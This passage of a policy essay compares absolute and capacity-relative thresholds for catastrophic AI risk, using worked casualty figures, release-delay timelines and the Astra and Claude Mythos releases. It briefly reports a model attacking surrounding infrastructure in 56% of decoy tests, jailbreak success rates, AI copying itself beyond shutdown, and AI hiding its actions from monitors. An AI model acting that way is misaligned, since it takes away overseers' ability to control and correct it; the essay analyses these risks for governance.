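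But a report comes after the injury, and the New York clause preserves other duties but creates none. SB 53's main duties before release, such as setting capability thresholds and reducing the risks developers find, concern catastrophic risks. If California replaced its figure of 50 people with a capacity-relative rule, those duties would no longer cover a model that could help kill 250 people in a well-equipped region. The reply works only if legislators first write other rules requiring safeguards against such attacks.

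An absolute rule also leaves some deaths to ordinary safety rules, but a limit of 50 deaths caps the number per incident. Under the capacity-relative rule, that number grows with hospital capacity. A country that could treat 100,000 people could lose 5,000 of them without crossing the threshold.

### Where each rule would set the threshold

We can compare the rules using the earlier model, in which 5% of treated patients and 40% of untreated patients die. If the absolute limit is 50 deaths, a region that can treat 500 people reaches it at about 563 patients. Of the 500 treated patients, 25 die, and the other 25 deaths come from 25 ÷ 0.4 = 62.5 untreated patients. The table gives the results for four levels of capacity.

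| Patients the region can treat | Patients needed to reach 50 deaths | Patients needed to exceed capacity | Expected deaths when patients just exceed capacity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 300 | 201 | 10 |
| 500 | 563 | 501 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,001 | 50 |
| 5,000 | 1,000 | 5,001 | 250 |

The absolute rule therefore also moves with capacity, because it counts deaths and treatment prevents some of them. Up to 1,000 beds, where C is capacity,

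patients needed to reach 50 deaths = 125 + 0.875 × C

Each extra bed raises the number of patients needed to trigger the absolute rule by almost one. Beyond 1,000 beds, adding more doesn't raise that number further, because deaths among treated patients alone reach 50.

As a result, the rules differ most where capacity is high. Below 1,000 beds, their triggers differ by at most 125 patients, although that is a big difference for a village clinic. At 5,000 beds, they differ by about 4,000 patients.

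To turn these figures into capability thresholds, a developer has to estimate how many people an attacker could harm with each model's help. Suppose an attacker could poison 125 people with help from the first generation of models, and that number doubles with each generation. In the region with 200 beds, the capacity-relative rule requires safeguards from the second generation, when an attacker could poison 250 people, and the absolute rule requires them from the third. In the region with 5,000 beds, the absolute rule requires them from the fourth generation, and the capacity-relative rule from the seventh.

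Legislators can make an absolute rule much less dependent on capacity by counting injuries as well as deaths. SB 53 covers the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people. If everyone who needs a hospital bed counts as seriously injured, an attack that leaves 51 people needing one crosses the threshold whether the region has 200 beds or 5,000. OpenAI's compliance document gives the figure of 50 only for "fatalities". Counting only deaths would make the threshold more dependent on capacity again, because hospital capacity affects how many of the injured die.

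A developer can also define the capability threshold without either calculation. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had become the company's first model to meet the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. The company based this on Astra's ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, so it didn't need to predict how many people an attack would kill or how quickly technicians could install patches. Someone still has to justify setting the threshold at that ability rather than a lesser one, and the justification depends on the harm the ability could cause.

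### Several attacks at once

Suppose that three attackers each poison 300 people in a region that can treat 500. If the attacks come months apart, each one kills 15 people, for a total of 45. If they come on the same day, 900 people need 500 beds, and the number of deaths is

0.05 × 500 + 0.4 × 400 = 25 + 160 = 185

If three attackers each used a different company's model, and each developer considered only one attack, each developer would have predicted 15 deaths and enough beds. None would have predicted a catastrophe under either rule.

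American laws count harm "arising from a single incident", so they can treat identical attacks differently. If the hospitals fill up in the order of the attacks, the first attack leads to 15 deaths, the second to 50 and the third to 120. If only deaths counted, the third attack alone would exceed 50, even though all three attackers did the same thing. Counting serious injuries avoids this problem for poisonings, since each attack injures 300 people, but it doesn't help with financial losses, which may still be spread over many incidents.

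California came close to adopting broader wording for cyberattacks. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047, covered mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from "a cyberattack or series of cyberattacks" on critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, as Johnson notes in *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*. Its wording would have let officials add up the harm from several attacks involving one model, but probably not from attacks involving three companies' models.

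Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, pointed out that under an early version of Anthropic's policy, several models could each stay below a catastrophe threshold but exceed it together. Kasirzadeh suggested simulating how models interact, but warned against relying on simulations alone.

A simpler remedy is to stop developers from counting the same beds. If each of the three developers could count only a third of the region's beds, about 167, each would predict about 62 deaths instead of 15. That is above the limit of 50, and the three predictions would add up to the correct total. A regulator would have to decide how to divide the beds, and each share would shrink as more developers released similar models.

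Simultaneous attacks are normal in cybercrime. Most of the harm that Anterola and colleagues attribute to AI comes from small attacks, which may all take up the same security staff's time. A capacity-relative rule could account for this by comparing the total work each month with what the staff can handle that month. An absolute limit on yearly losses would also count the small attacks.

### Whose capacity counts

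Developers often release a model in many countries at once, so they need to know which country's capacity to use. Suppose a model is available in three countries, which can treat 200, 500 and 5,000 patients, and its developer is based in the country that can treat 5,000. The table shows the largest attack that would stay within the chosen capacity, and how many people it would kill in each country.

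| Capacity used for the threshold | Largest attack within that capacity | Deaths in the 200-bed country | Deaths in the 500-bed country | Deaths in the 5,000-bed country |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The developer's own country | 5,000 patients | 1,930 | 1,825 | 250 |
| The average of the three | 1,900 patients | 690 | 585 | 95 |
| The weakest country | 200 patients | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Using the developer's own country leaves people elsewhere to bear most of the risk. Using the average doesn't solve this, because none of the three countries has 1,900 beds, and patients in the weakest country can't use spare beds abroad unless someone can move them there in time.

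Basing the threshold on the weakest country's capacity to respond protects everyone, but it can make the threshold absurdly low. If one country has no antidote to a poison, a single victim exceeds its capacity, and almost any model that could help a poisoner would need safeguards everywhere. A workable version would require a minimum number of victims and count help from neighbouring countries that could arrive in time.

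The best rule depends on how far an attacker can reach. Cyberattacks often cross borders, so the weakest likely target matters most, regardless of where the model is sold. For chemical attacks, the places where attackers live matter more. Gandhi and colleagues designed their framework for whole countries but note that assessors could adapt it to regions, cities or industries. That would often be better, since national totals can hide local shortages.

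Under an absolute rule, developers would still have to predict where an attack was likely, because the death toll would depend on the country. An attack on 300 people would kill 50 in the weakest of the three countries but only 15 in either of the others. Developers wouldn't have to choose which country's hospital capacity to use in defining a catastrophe, though.

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It applies to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in the state, but its definition of catastrophic risk doesn't specify where the victims must be, so on a plain reading 51 deaths abroad would count. SB 1047 was narrower on cyberattacks, because it defined critical infrastructure by the effects its loss would have in California.

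Even a government that cares only about its own citizens has reason to consider harm in other countries. CNAS advised the United States to plan for AI-related catastrophes abroad that might affect it. An engineered virus released in a country with poor disease surveillance could reach American hospitals before anyone had identified it.

### Incentives, manipulation and lost capacity

A capacity-relative rule creates a moral hazard, because developers can take more risk while other people pay for the protection. Suppose a region doubles its capacity from 500 patients to 1,000. The largest attack within its capacity also doubles, and expected deaths from that attack rise from 25 to 50. Taxpayers paid for the new beds, but developers may use up the extra safety by releasing more capable models. A government that foresees this might build fewer hospitals. Under the absolute rule, the extra beds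 also allow more capable models, but the limit stays at 50 deaths.

Legislators could reduce the problem by using society's capacity to respond in a chosen year as the baseline, much as OpenAI compares its models with the tools of 2021. New hospital beds would then save lives without raising the threshold. Governments would still have a reason to add beds, since they are useful in other emergencies.

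Manipulation is harder to prevent. A developer that wants to release a model benefits from a high estimate of capacity, and officials may want their country to look well prepared. Gandhi and colleagues would let assessors rely on questionnaires that local officials fill in. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, which could easily include an optimistic estimate of available beds. Anterola and colleagues point out that a weak or unverifiable threshold at one company also puts pressure on others to match it.

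An independent agency could publish the capacity figures and require every developer to use them. This would be worth doing even under an absolute rule that counts deaths, because where capacity is low, developers could manipulate that rule nearly as easily as a capacity-relative one. In a region with fewer than 900 beds, overestimating capacity by 100 beds raises the absolute trigger by about 88 patients and the capacity-relative trigger by 100.

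People can also argue over the fixed number itself. Kasirzadeh warned that companies might push for a higher death toll to avoid strict rules, and saw no rigorous justification for the figures in use. The figure in SB 53 fell while the bill was before the legislature, from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries in an earlier version to 50 in the final one, according to two California Assembly analyses. But the number appeared in a public bill, and the final version applies to every covered developer. Without an official figure, a company could choose a new estimate of society's capacity to respond for each model.

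Capacity may also fall after a release. Suppose a region can treat 1,000 people when a developer releases a model that could help someone poison 900. The expected death toll is 45, and neither rule requires safeguards. If a winter flu epidemic then fills 600 of the beds, the same attack would kill

0.05 × 400 + 0.4 × 500 = 220

The developer could allow for this by using the capacity expected in a bad month, which here is 400, instead of the capacity on the day of release. OpenAI already records foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk "may no longer hold", and could include a loss of hospital capacity among them. Such a record is much less useful once anyone can download the weights, because the company no longer controls access to the model. The initial estimate for an open-weight model should therefore be especially cautious.

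Poorer countries could lose out whichever country's capacity a developer uses to set the threshold. If the threshold reflects rich countries' hospitals, people in poor countries could face attacks that their own hospitals can't handle. If developers apply stricter limits where capacity is low, doctors and security staff there may lose access to tools that would help them catch up. A developer can ease this conflict by restricting only dangerous requests and leaving the model available for ordinary work.

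An absolute limit on deaths counts victims in rich and poor countries equally, but the ruin of a small country such as Dominica can still fall below a high limit.

### Combining the two rules

Legislators and developers can combine the rules in several ways. The table shows how many patients would trigger each design, using the same death rates and the limit of 50 deaths.

| Patients the region can treat | Either test is enough | Both tests are required | Fixed ceiling with an earlier trigger |
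| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 201 | 300 | 140, then 300 |
| 500 | 501 | 563 | 350, then 563 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,001 | 700, then 1,000 |
| 5,000 | 1,000 | 5,001 | 1,000 |

If meeting either test is enough, safeguards apply at the lower of the two triggers. The EU's aid fund for major disasters works this way. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) offers a similar definition for AI, but for far greater harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global social and political order.

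This design covers both the small island that ran out of beds and the large country that lost 2,000 people despite having enough beds. However, the strictest safeguards may then depend on a poor estimate of capacity. In a region with 200 beds, the 201st patient raises expected deaths by less than 0.5 but triggers the same duties as an attack that kills many people.

Requiring harm to meet both tests avoids false alarms but misses both the island and the large country. OpenAI's criteria for the risks it tracks most closely are similar, since a risk must be both severe and "instantaneous or irremediable". Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that the company considers only threats that meet all five of its criteria, which include being measurable. The objection is strong if exceeding society's capacity to respond is a required test, because a developer could then overlook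 a deadly attack just by assuming that hospitals would cope.

A fixed ceiling with an earlier trigger separates the two jobs. The ceiling of 50 deaths applies everywhere and leads to full safeguards. Where capacity is low, lighter duties such as extra testing or a warning to the local authorities begin sooner. In the table, these duties begin at 70% of capacity, the level of intensive-care use at which survival among Swiss COVID-19 patients began to fall. The 5,000-bed region has no earlier trigger because 70% of its capacity is 3,500 patients, well above the ceiling.

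This is the best of the three designs for most attacks. Developers can never use extra hospital beds to justify more than 50 expected deaths, and a mistake about the earlier trigger only makes a light duty start too early or too late. But the light duty has to be easy to meet or apply only locally. If one small clinic's capacity could delay a release worldwide, developers would face the same problem as with a threshold set by the weakest country.

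The earlier trigger is more useful when the ceiling is higher. If the ceiling is 50 deaths or serious injuries, as in California, an earlier trigger helps only places with fewer than about 73 beds. If it is 2,000 deaths or grave injuries, at the low end of OpenAI's "thousands", an earlier trigger would help places with up to about 2,850 beds. Companies that set a high ceiling therefore have the most reason to add a capacity test.

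For AI systems that could escape control, the capacity test should lead directly to full safeguards. Nobody can yet estimate the number of deaths well enough to rely on a ceiling, and once deaths began it might be too late to respond. A developer can instead set the capability threshold at the point where a model could copy itself out of reach faster than the security team could find it and shut it down.

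## Mitigation and release under each rule

A fixed ceiling on deaths allows a developer to stay below it either by making its model harder to misuse or by relying on other people to make society better able to withstand an attack. Two AI companies faced this choice in 2026 with models that could find and exploit serious software flaws. Both relied mainly on restricting their models but also gave defenders special access.

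### What counts as mitigation

Under an absolute rule, any measure that lowers expected harm counts as mitigation, whoever carries it out. Under a capacity-relative rule, a measure counts if it reduces the need for a response or increases society's capacity to respond. Increasing that capacity also raises the threshold.

Suppose an attack poisons 1,100 people in a region that can treat 500. As before, 5% of treated patients and 40% of untreated patients die, and the absolute limit is 50 deaths. The home antidote kits in the last row lower the death rates to 2% with hospital care and 5% without it.

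| Measure | Who pays | Victims | Beds | Deaths | Absolute rule | Capacity-relative rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Nobody | 1,100 | 500 | 265 | Catastrophic | Catastrophic |
| Model safeguards that limit the attack to 400 victims | Developer and its customers | 400 | 500 | 20 | Not catastrophic | Not catastrophic |
| 600 more beds | Taxpayers | 1,100 | 1,100 | 55 | Catastrophic | Not catastrophic |
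| Antidote kits in every home | Taxpayers | 1,100 | 500 | 40 | Not catastrophic | Catastrophic |

The extra beds satisfy the capacity-relative rule but leave 55 people dead. The kits save more lives, but the region is still 600 beds short, so the attack remains a catastrophe under that rule unless regulators count a kit at home as treatment. Arresting would-be attackers makes an attack less likely but not smaller, so it counts only towards the separate limit on likelihood that both rules need.

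Fixing capacity at an earlier year's level would reduce the moral hazard of the capacity-relative rule, but it would give no credit for the 210 lives that the 600 new beds would save, which an absolute rule would count in full.

### Who pays and who is accountable

Developers pay for model safeguards first. OpenAI estimated in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its new monitoring system used roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitored. Safeguards also burden customers by raising prices or blocking legitimate work.

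Organisations other than the AI developer pay for most response capacity. Hospitals buy beds, and water companies pay technicians to install patches. Operators of critical infrastructure have long lacked the budget, staff and time to improve their defences, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026). A developer that justifies a release by counting on these operators to improve their defences is therefore relying on some of the organisations least able to do so.

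Accountability is clearer under an absolute rule, because the developer is responsible for the whole estimate. If it predicted few deaths because a region had promised new hospital beds, and the region never built them, the developer has to add safeguards. Under a capacity-relative rule, the promised beds would be part of the threshold. After an attack, the developer could blame the region for not building them, and the region could blame the developer for releasing the model. Regulators could limit such disputes by counting only capacity that works on the day of release, and by making developers help pay for any extra capacity they rely on.

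Some societies may have no spare capacity to respond to further harm. Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues (2026), in *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI*, a strategy by Estonian officials, bankers and academics, judge that most nations already face more cyberattacks than they can defend against. If they are right, a capacity-relative threshold for cyberattacks would be unreasonably low in most countries, not just the weakest.

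### Adaptation along the causal chain

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives a fuller account of what people outside the AI companies can do. It defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability without changing which capabilities exist or how widely they spread. It compares this to climate policy, where governments build flood defences as well as cutting emissions.

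They divide the path from an AI system to its effects into five steps. Developers can intervene before the first two, while adaptation comes later, through avoidance, defence or remedy. The table applies these steps to one of their examples, a terrorist attack on critical infrastructure, with a power grid as the target.

| Step | What happens | What could prevent or reduce it |
| --- | --- | --- |
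| Development | A company trains a model that can exploit flaws in control software | Training the model to refuse such requests |
| Diffusion | Terrorists gain access to the model | Releasing it in stages; removing customers who break the rules |
| Use | They launch an attack with its help | Avoidance: international agreements to track and prosecute attackers |
| Initial harm | The power fails | Defence: using AI to find and patch flaws; sharing warnings between operators |
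| Impact | Patients die and businesses lose money | Remedy: backup power for hospitals; drills for restarting the grid; compensation |

In the formula N × P × h, avoidance mainly lowers the number of attempts, defence lowers their chance of success, and remedy lowers the harm from each success. Suppose terrorists attempt 20 attacks a year, 5% succeed, and each blackout kills 100 people:

20 × 0.05 × 100 = 100 expected deaths a year

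A new model then triples the success rate to 15%, which raises expected deaths to 300. To bring them back to 100 through remedy alone, hospitals and grid operators would have to cut the deaths per blackout by two-thirds. Avoidance, defence and remedy could together achieve the same result if each cut expected deaths by about 31%, because 0.69 × 0.69 × 0.69 ≈ 0.33. Several modest measures can therefore offset a large increase in danger, as long as none depends on another.

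Under a capacity-relative rule, backup generators raise the threshold because they let hospitals keep more patients alive in a blackout. Patching prevents some blackouts but leaves the threshold unchanged, because hospitals are no better prepared for the blackouts that still happen.

Bernardi and colleagues give three reasons for not relying on restrictions alone. As training gets cheaper, more people can build a model with a given ability. Training GPT-3 cost at least an estimated $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. Safeguards can also fail, and they block useful work along with harmful work. For example, a model that knows no virology can't help terrorists or vaccine researchers.

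These are reasons to add adaptation to safeguards, as Bernardi and colleagues recommend, but not to replace safeguards with it. Adaptation can also be slow. Societies took decades to act against smoking after people widely understood its dangers. To do better with AI, a society has to keep identifying risks, choosing responses and checking whether they work. Bernardi and colleagues call the capacity to do this resilience, which is close to what Gandhi and colleagues call adaptive capacity. Bernardi and colleagues want AI companies to release models in stages so that society has more time to adapt.

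### When a delay helps

How much time a society has to prepare for a capability depends on how fast it spreads. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner calls the period between a capability's appearance in the most advanced models and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". During that period, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

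Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, was arguing against keeping dangerous capabilities out of circulation indefinitely. Training the most advanced model of the day always takes enormous computing power. But once someone has reached a given level of ability, the cost of reaching it again falls quickly, and within a couple of years the same ability may run on a high-end gaming chip. Governments would have to watch more and more people to contain it. Nuclear weapons are easier to control because they need enriched uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University also stresses this physical bottleneck.

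Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying when a capability becomes widely available, for example by keeping their best models private. Researchers can also lengthen it by forecasting the capability earlier, so that preparation starts sooner. Toner thought the buffer had already begun for AI that helps novices create known pathogens.

A simple timeline shows when a delay is useful. Suppose a dangerous hacking ability first appears in month 0. Hospitals need 12 months to replace their outdated software, or six if they can use the new model to help (invented figures). The number of months they spend unprotected is

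month when hospitals finish − month when attackers gain access

| Decision | Hospitals start | Hospitals finish | Attackers gain access | Months unprotected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Immediate public release; hospitals don't use the model | 0 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Six-month delay; hospitals start at once without the model | 0 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Six-month delay; hospitals wait for the release | 6 | 18 | 6 | 12 |
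| Six-month delay; hospitals get the model at once | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Twelve-month delay without the model; a rival publishes a similar one in month 8 | 0 | 12 | 8 | 4 |

If hospitals do nothing until the release, the delay is wasted. They are unprotected for as long as they would have been without the delay, and everyone else goes without a useful model for six months. The last four months of the twelve-month delay are also wasted, because attackers can already use the rival's model.

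Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, considers such delays harmful. Models with published weights are only a few months behind the best private ones. Attackers can remove the safety training from these models, so they have little reason to use a private model whose owner is watching them. Defenders outnumber attackers and have more computing power, so Saxe would give defenders the best models quickly, with monitoring for abuse.

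In the example, an immediate release would let hospitals finish in month 6, leaving them unprotected for six months. A six-month delay in which they don't get the model would be no better. A delay in which they do get it would be better than either, so the dispute depends largely on whether developers can get restricted models to enough of the right defenders. Large software companies are easy to find, but the thousands of hospitals and water companies that use their products are much harder to reach.

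Access to AI isn't enough for defenders either. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warns in *One does not simply defend agentically* that defenders can't use AI in the same way as attackers. A likely reason, which Raieste and colleagues point out, is that defenders must act lawfully and reliably. An attacker loses little if nine out of ten AI-written exploits fail, but a hospital can't accept patches that crash its computers nine times out of ten.

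Defenders now have much less time to respond after a software flaw is announced. According to Raieste and colleagues, attackers took about two months on average to exploit widely used flaws in 2018–19, but only five days by 2023. A buffer of several months is therefore best used for lasting changes, such as replacing unsupported software or automating updates.

Toner doesn't promise that the strategy will work. It could fail if someone discovered a technique that suddenly made models already in circulation better at hacking, or if several threats arrived together.

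### Astra

Astra was the first test of OpenAI's rules for models at the "Critical" level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced a pause in any work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, partly because of the Hugging Face break-in.

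OpenAI confirmed Astra's Critical rating on 1 September, based partly on expert-led tests. The model found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. It also gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary account.

OpenAI nevertheless judged that Astra's safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough for release. The main ones were:

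- training to refuse harmful requests, with stricter limits for accounts that OpenAI considers risky;
- monitoring of the model's reasoning and actions, which can automatically stop unauthorised activity;
- access to the most advanced cyber abilities for a small group of testers first, and then for defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. The improvement is large, but a persistent attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten would succeed is

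1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 59%

The figure for a real attack should be lower, since OpenAI also uses separate filters and can ban accounts. Some requests will probably still get through, and the harm will then depend on how well the target can defend itself and recover.

OpenAI also tested the danger from the model itself, using decoy systems to see whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving a hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56% of the tests without production safeguards, and Astra never did.

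All these reasons for release concern the model and OpenAI's control over it. The company did not argue that technicians could now patch faster or that hospitals could recover sooner. It used Astra's delay to strengthen its own protections rather than to let them catch up. Defensive capacity mattered mainly in deciding who should get the strongest abilities.

Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may also mistakenly slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

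### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic used a delay more explicitly. On 7 April 2026, it announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. In the model's system card, which describes its abilities and safety tests, Anthropic attributed the decision to a "large increase in capabilities". Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that the company feared more large-scale AI-driven cyberattacks that year.

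Anthropic instead gave the model to defenders through *Project Glasswing*. The project's launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The model found thousands of previously unknown flaws.

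Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos to security researchers to give the software industry time to prepare, according to software developer Willison (2026) in the post *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. The restriction is an adaptation buffer in practice, but it didn't follow from a capability threshold, because Anthropic's policy had none for cyberattacks. The newsletter Hybrid Horizons notes that Anthropic explicitly denied that its Responsible Scaling Policy had required the restriction.

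The buffer before public release lasted only nine weeks from the announcement. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a general-use model of the same class. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that Fable 5 automatically passes risky requests about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* shows that the company has kept this division.

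Anthropic had said from the start that wider access would depend on whether it could build good enough safeguards. It did not make access depend on how many flaws maintainers had fixed or how many users had installed the fixes. Defensive capacity was therefore a reason to begin the delay but did not determine when it ended. The strongest version stayed restricted, which gave defenders more time to prepare for its full abilities, though that extra time would end if another developer offered something similar.

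Anthropic could instead have used a release condition based on capacity, such as waiting until maintainers had fixed 90% of the most serious flaws its partners found and most users had installed the fixes. This condition would have been hard to meet. Many owners of outdated PHP websites still had not upgraded that October, and some may never do so. Because waiting for every website could delay release indefinitely, a developer would have to decide which systems matter enough to wait for.

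### Proposals for building resilience

AI companies now want governments to make better use of such delays. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October 2026, describes a "defender's window", a brief period when AI may give defenders an advantage. It calls on governments to require companies that develop or host AI models, and organisations that use them, to secure the systems they control. It also calls for more investment in fixing old problems, such as insecure software and underfunded maintenance and recovery.

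Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) similarly recommends that governments and industry use the time between a breakthrough and its wider spread to strengthen the systems that attackers could target. Beyond cyberattacks, the plan includes stronger screening of customers and genetic sequences, and preparation for AI that could threaten encryption. It also gives more attention to what happens when safeguards fail. Governments would need recovery plans, exercises for severe incidents, secure channels for sharing warnings, and contacts in other countries.

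Both companies want controls on models as well as resilience. Microsoft wants mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, and laws that let officials restrict access to computing power if milder measures aren't enough. OpenAI wants stronger public institutions to evaluate models before release, and in October it promised separate proposals for slowing the most advanced development when safety falls behind.

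OpenAI and Microsoft would both gain from some of what they recommend. OpenAI sells cyber defence tools, which *Daybreak* advertises as "the defense the AI era demands". OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training, technical support and partnerships for essential services. If much of this consists of credits valued at the normal price, it costs OpenAI less than $1 billion. Some recipients may also become paying customers later. Microsoft sells security software and cloud services, so wider use of "AI-enabled defensive tools" would help its business too. Well over 100 organisations signed OpenAI's open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, and many of them also sell security products.

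Small water companies need help, and the firms with the best models may be the most able to provide it, so the advice can be right even though those firms have a commercial interest in it. That interest is still a reason to look for useful measures that earn them little, such as paying people to maintain free software, stocking spare equipment and practising how to run services on paper. In Anthropic's programme, the credits for its own model were worth up to 25 times as much as the donations to open-source security.

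Two other plans put more weight on such measures. *Resilience in the age of AI*, from the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit linked to the company, covers protective equipment and indoor air cleaning as well as cyber defence for organisations with few resources. Raieste and colleagues advise each country to choose a "Minimum Viable State", the few functions whose loss would endanger lives, finance, public order or the government, and to rehearse a fallback for each. Some of them also have commercial interests, including the lead author, who works for the technology company Nortal. Still, a developer could use their list to check whether a country's emergency services and payments would keep working during an attack, which is easier to determine than whether the country is resilient.

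### Where response cannot replace safeguards

Responding to harm can most easily replace a safeguard when people can undo the harm and have time to do so. If AI makes a common type of fraud more frequent, banks can block suspicious payments and refund the victims. A developer might then reasonably leave a useful model less restricted, provided the banks agree and can afford the refunds.

Treatment has a limit that refunds don't. In the attack on 1,100 people, enough beds for everyone would lower the deaths from 265 to 55, and more beds than that would save nobody. Extra beds can therefore make up for an increase in the likelihood of an attack of at most

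265 ÷ 55 ≈ 4.8 times

If a model made such an attack ten times as likely, expected deaths would more than double even if every victim got a hospital bed. Only a measure that prevents attacks or improves treatment could offset the remaining increase.

#### Irreversible harm

Nobody would be left to respond to human extinction. Less extreme harms can also become permanent if people act too late. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of AI disrupting the job market so badly that society becomes unstable, which would be harder to repair than the initial job losses. Compensation can replace lost income, but it can't reverse deaths. When a harm could be permanent, society has to rely more on safeguards or a slower release.

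#### Very fast harm

Safeguards also matter more when harm spreads faster than people can react. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system detects worrying behaviour. For the most serious alerts, staff are then supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. In the worst case, an AI system could keep working for an hour. That may be quick enough to stop a slow theft of data, but it would be too late if the AI could copy itself to outside computers in ten minutes. Anthropic found that Mythos needed 31 minutes to write an exploit for a known flaw in Windows.

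An automatic block can act in seconds, so for fast harm it is worth more than a larger response team.

#### Open weights

Bernardi and colleagues point out that developers can't recall published weights and that small teams can cheaply remove a model's safeguards. Society's response then has to replace most of those safeguards, whether or not it is adequate.

Preparation can still justify publishing the weights if it is done before release. If a government has already replaced the vulnerable software in its hospitals and tested the result, the developer can measure the remaining risk before deciding whether to publish. A plan to replace the software next year is a much weaker justification, because the project may run late.

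#### AI that weakens oversight

Every response depends on someone noticing the harm and being able to act. An AI system that hides its actions, or that people trust too much to check, can prevent both without damaging any hospitals or servers. Usable capacity would then fall while measured capacity stayed the same.

Bernardi and colleagues propose adaptations for a gradual loss of control, such as requiring human approval of important decisions and removing AI systems that make bad decisions. But they describe how people might come to rely on AI auditors because they could no longer follow the work themselves. Toner is much less optimistic about adapting to such a loss of control than to misuse, because humanity has no experience with machines more capable than itself.

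AI companies may increase this dependence as they try to improve security. OpenAI expects its models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. This could make defence much faster, but models trained in similar ways might share blind spots, so a monitor could miss the most important failures in the system it watches. Microsoft wants the most consequential AI systems to have a "safety brake" under outside control that can pause, isolate or shut them down. The brake has to be in place and tested before the system starts work, because it may not be able to stop a system that has already escaped.
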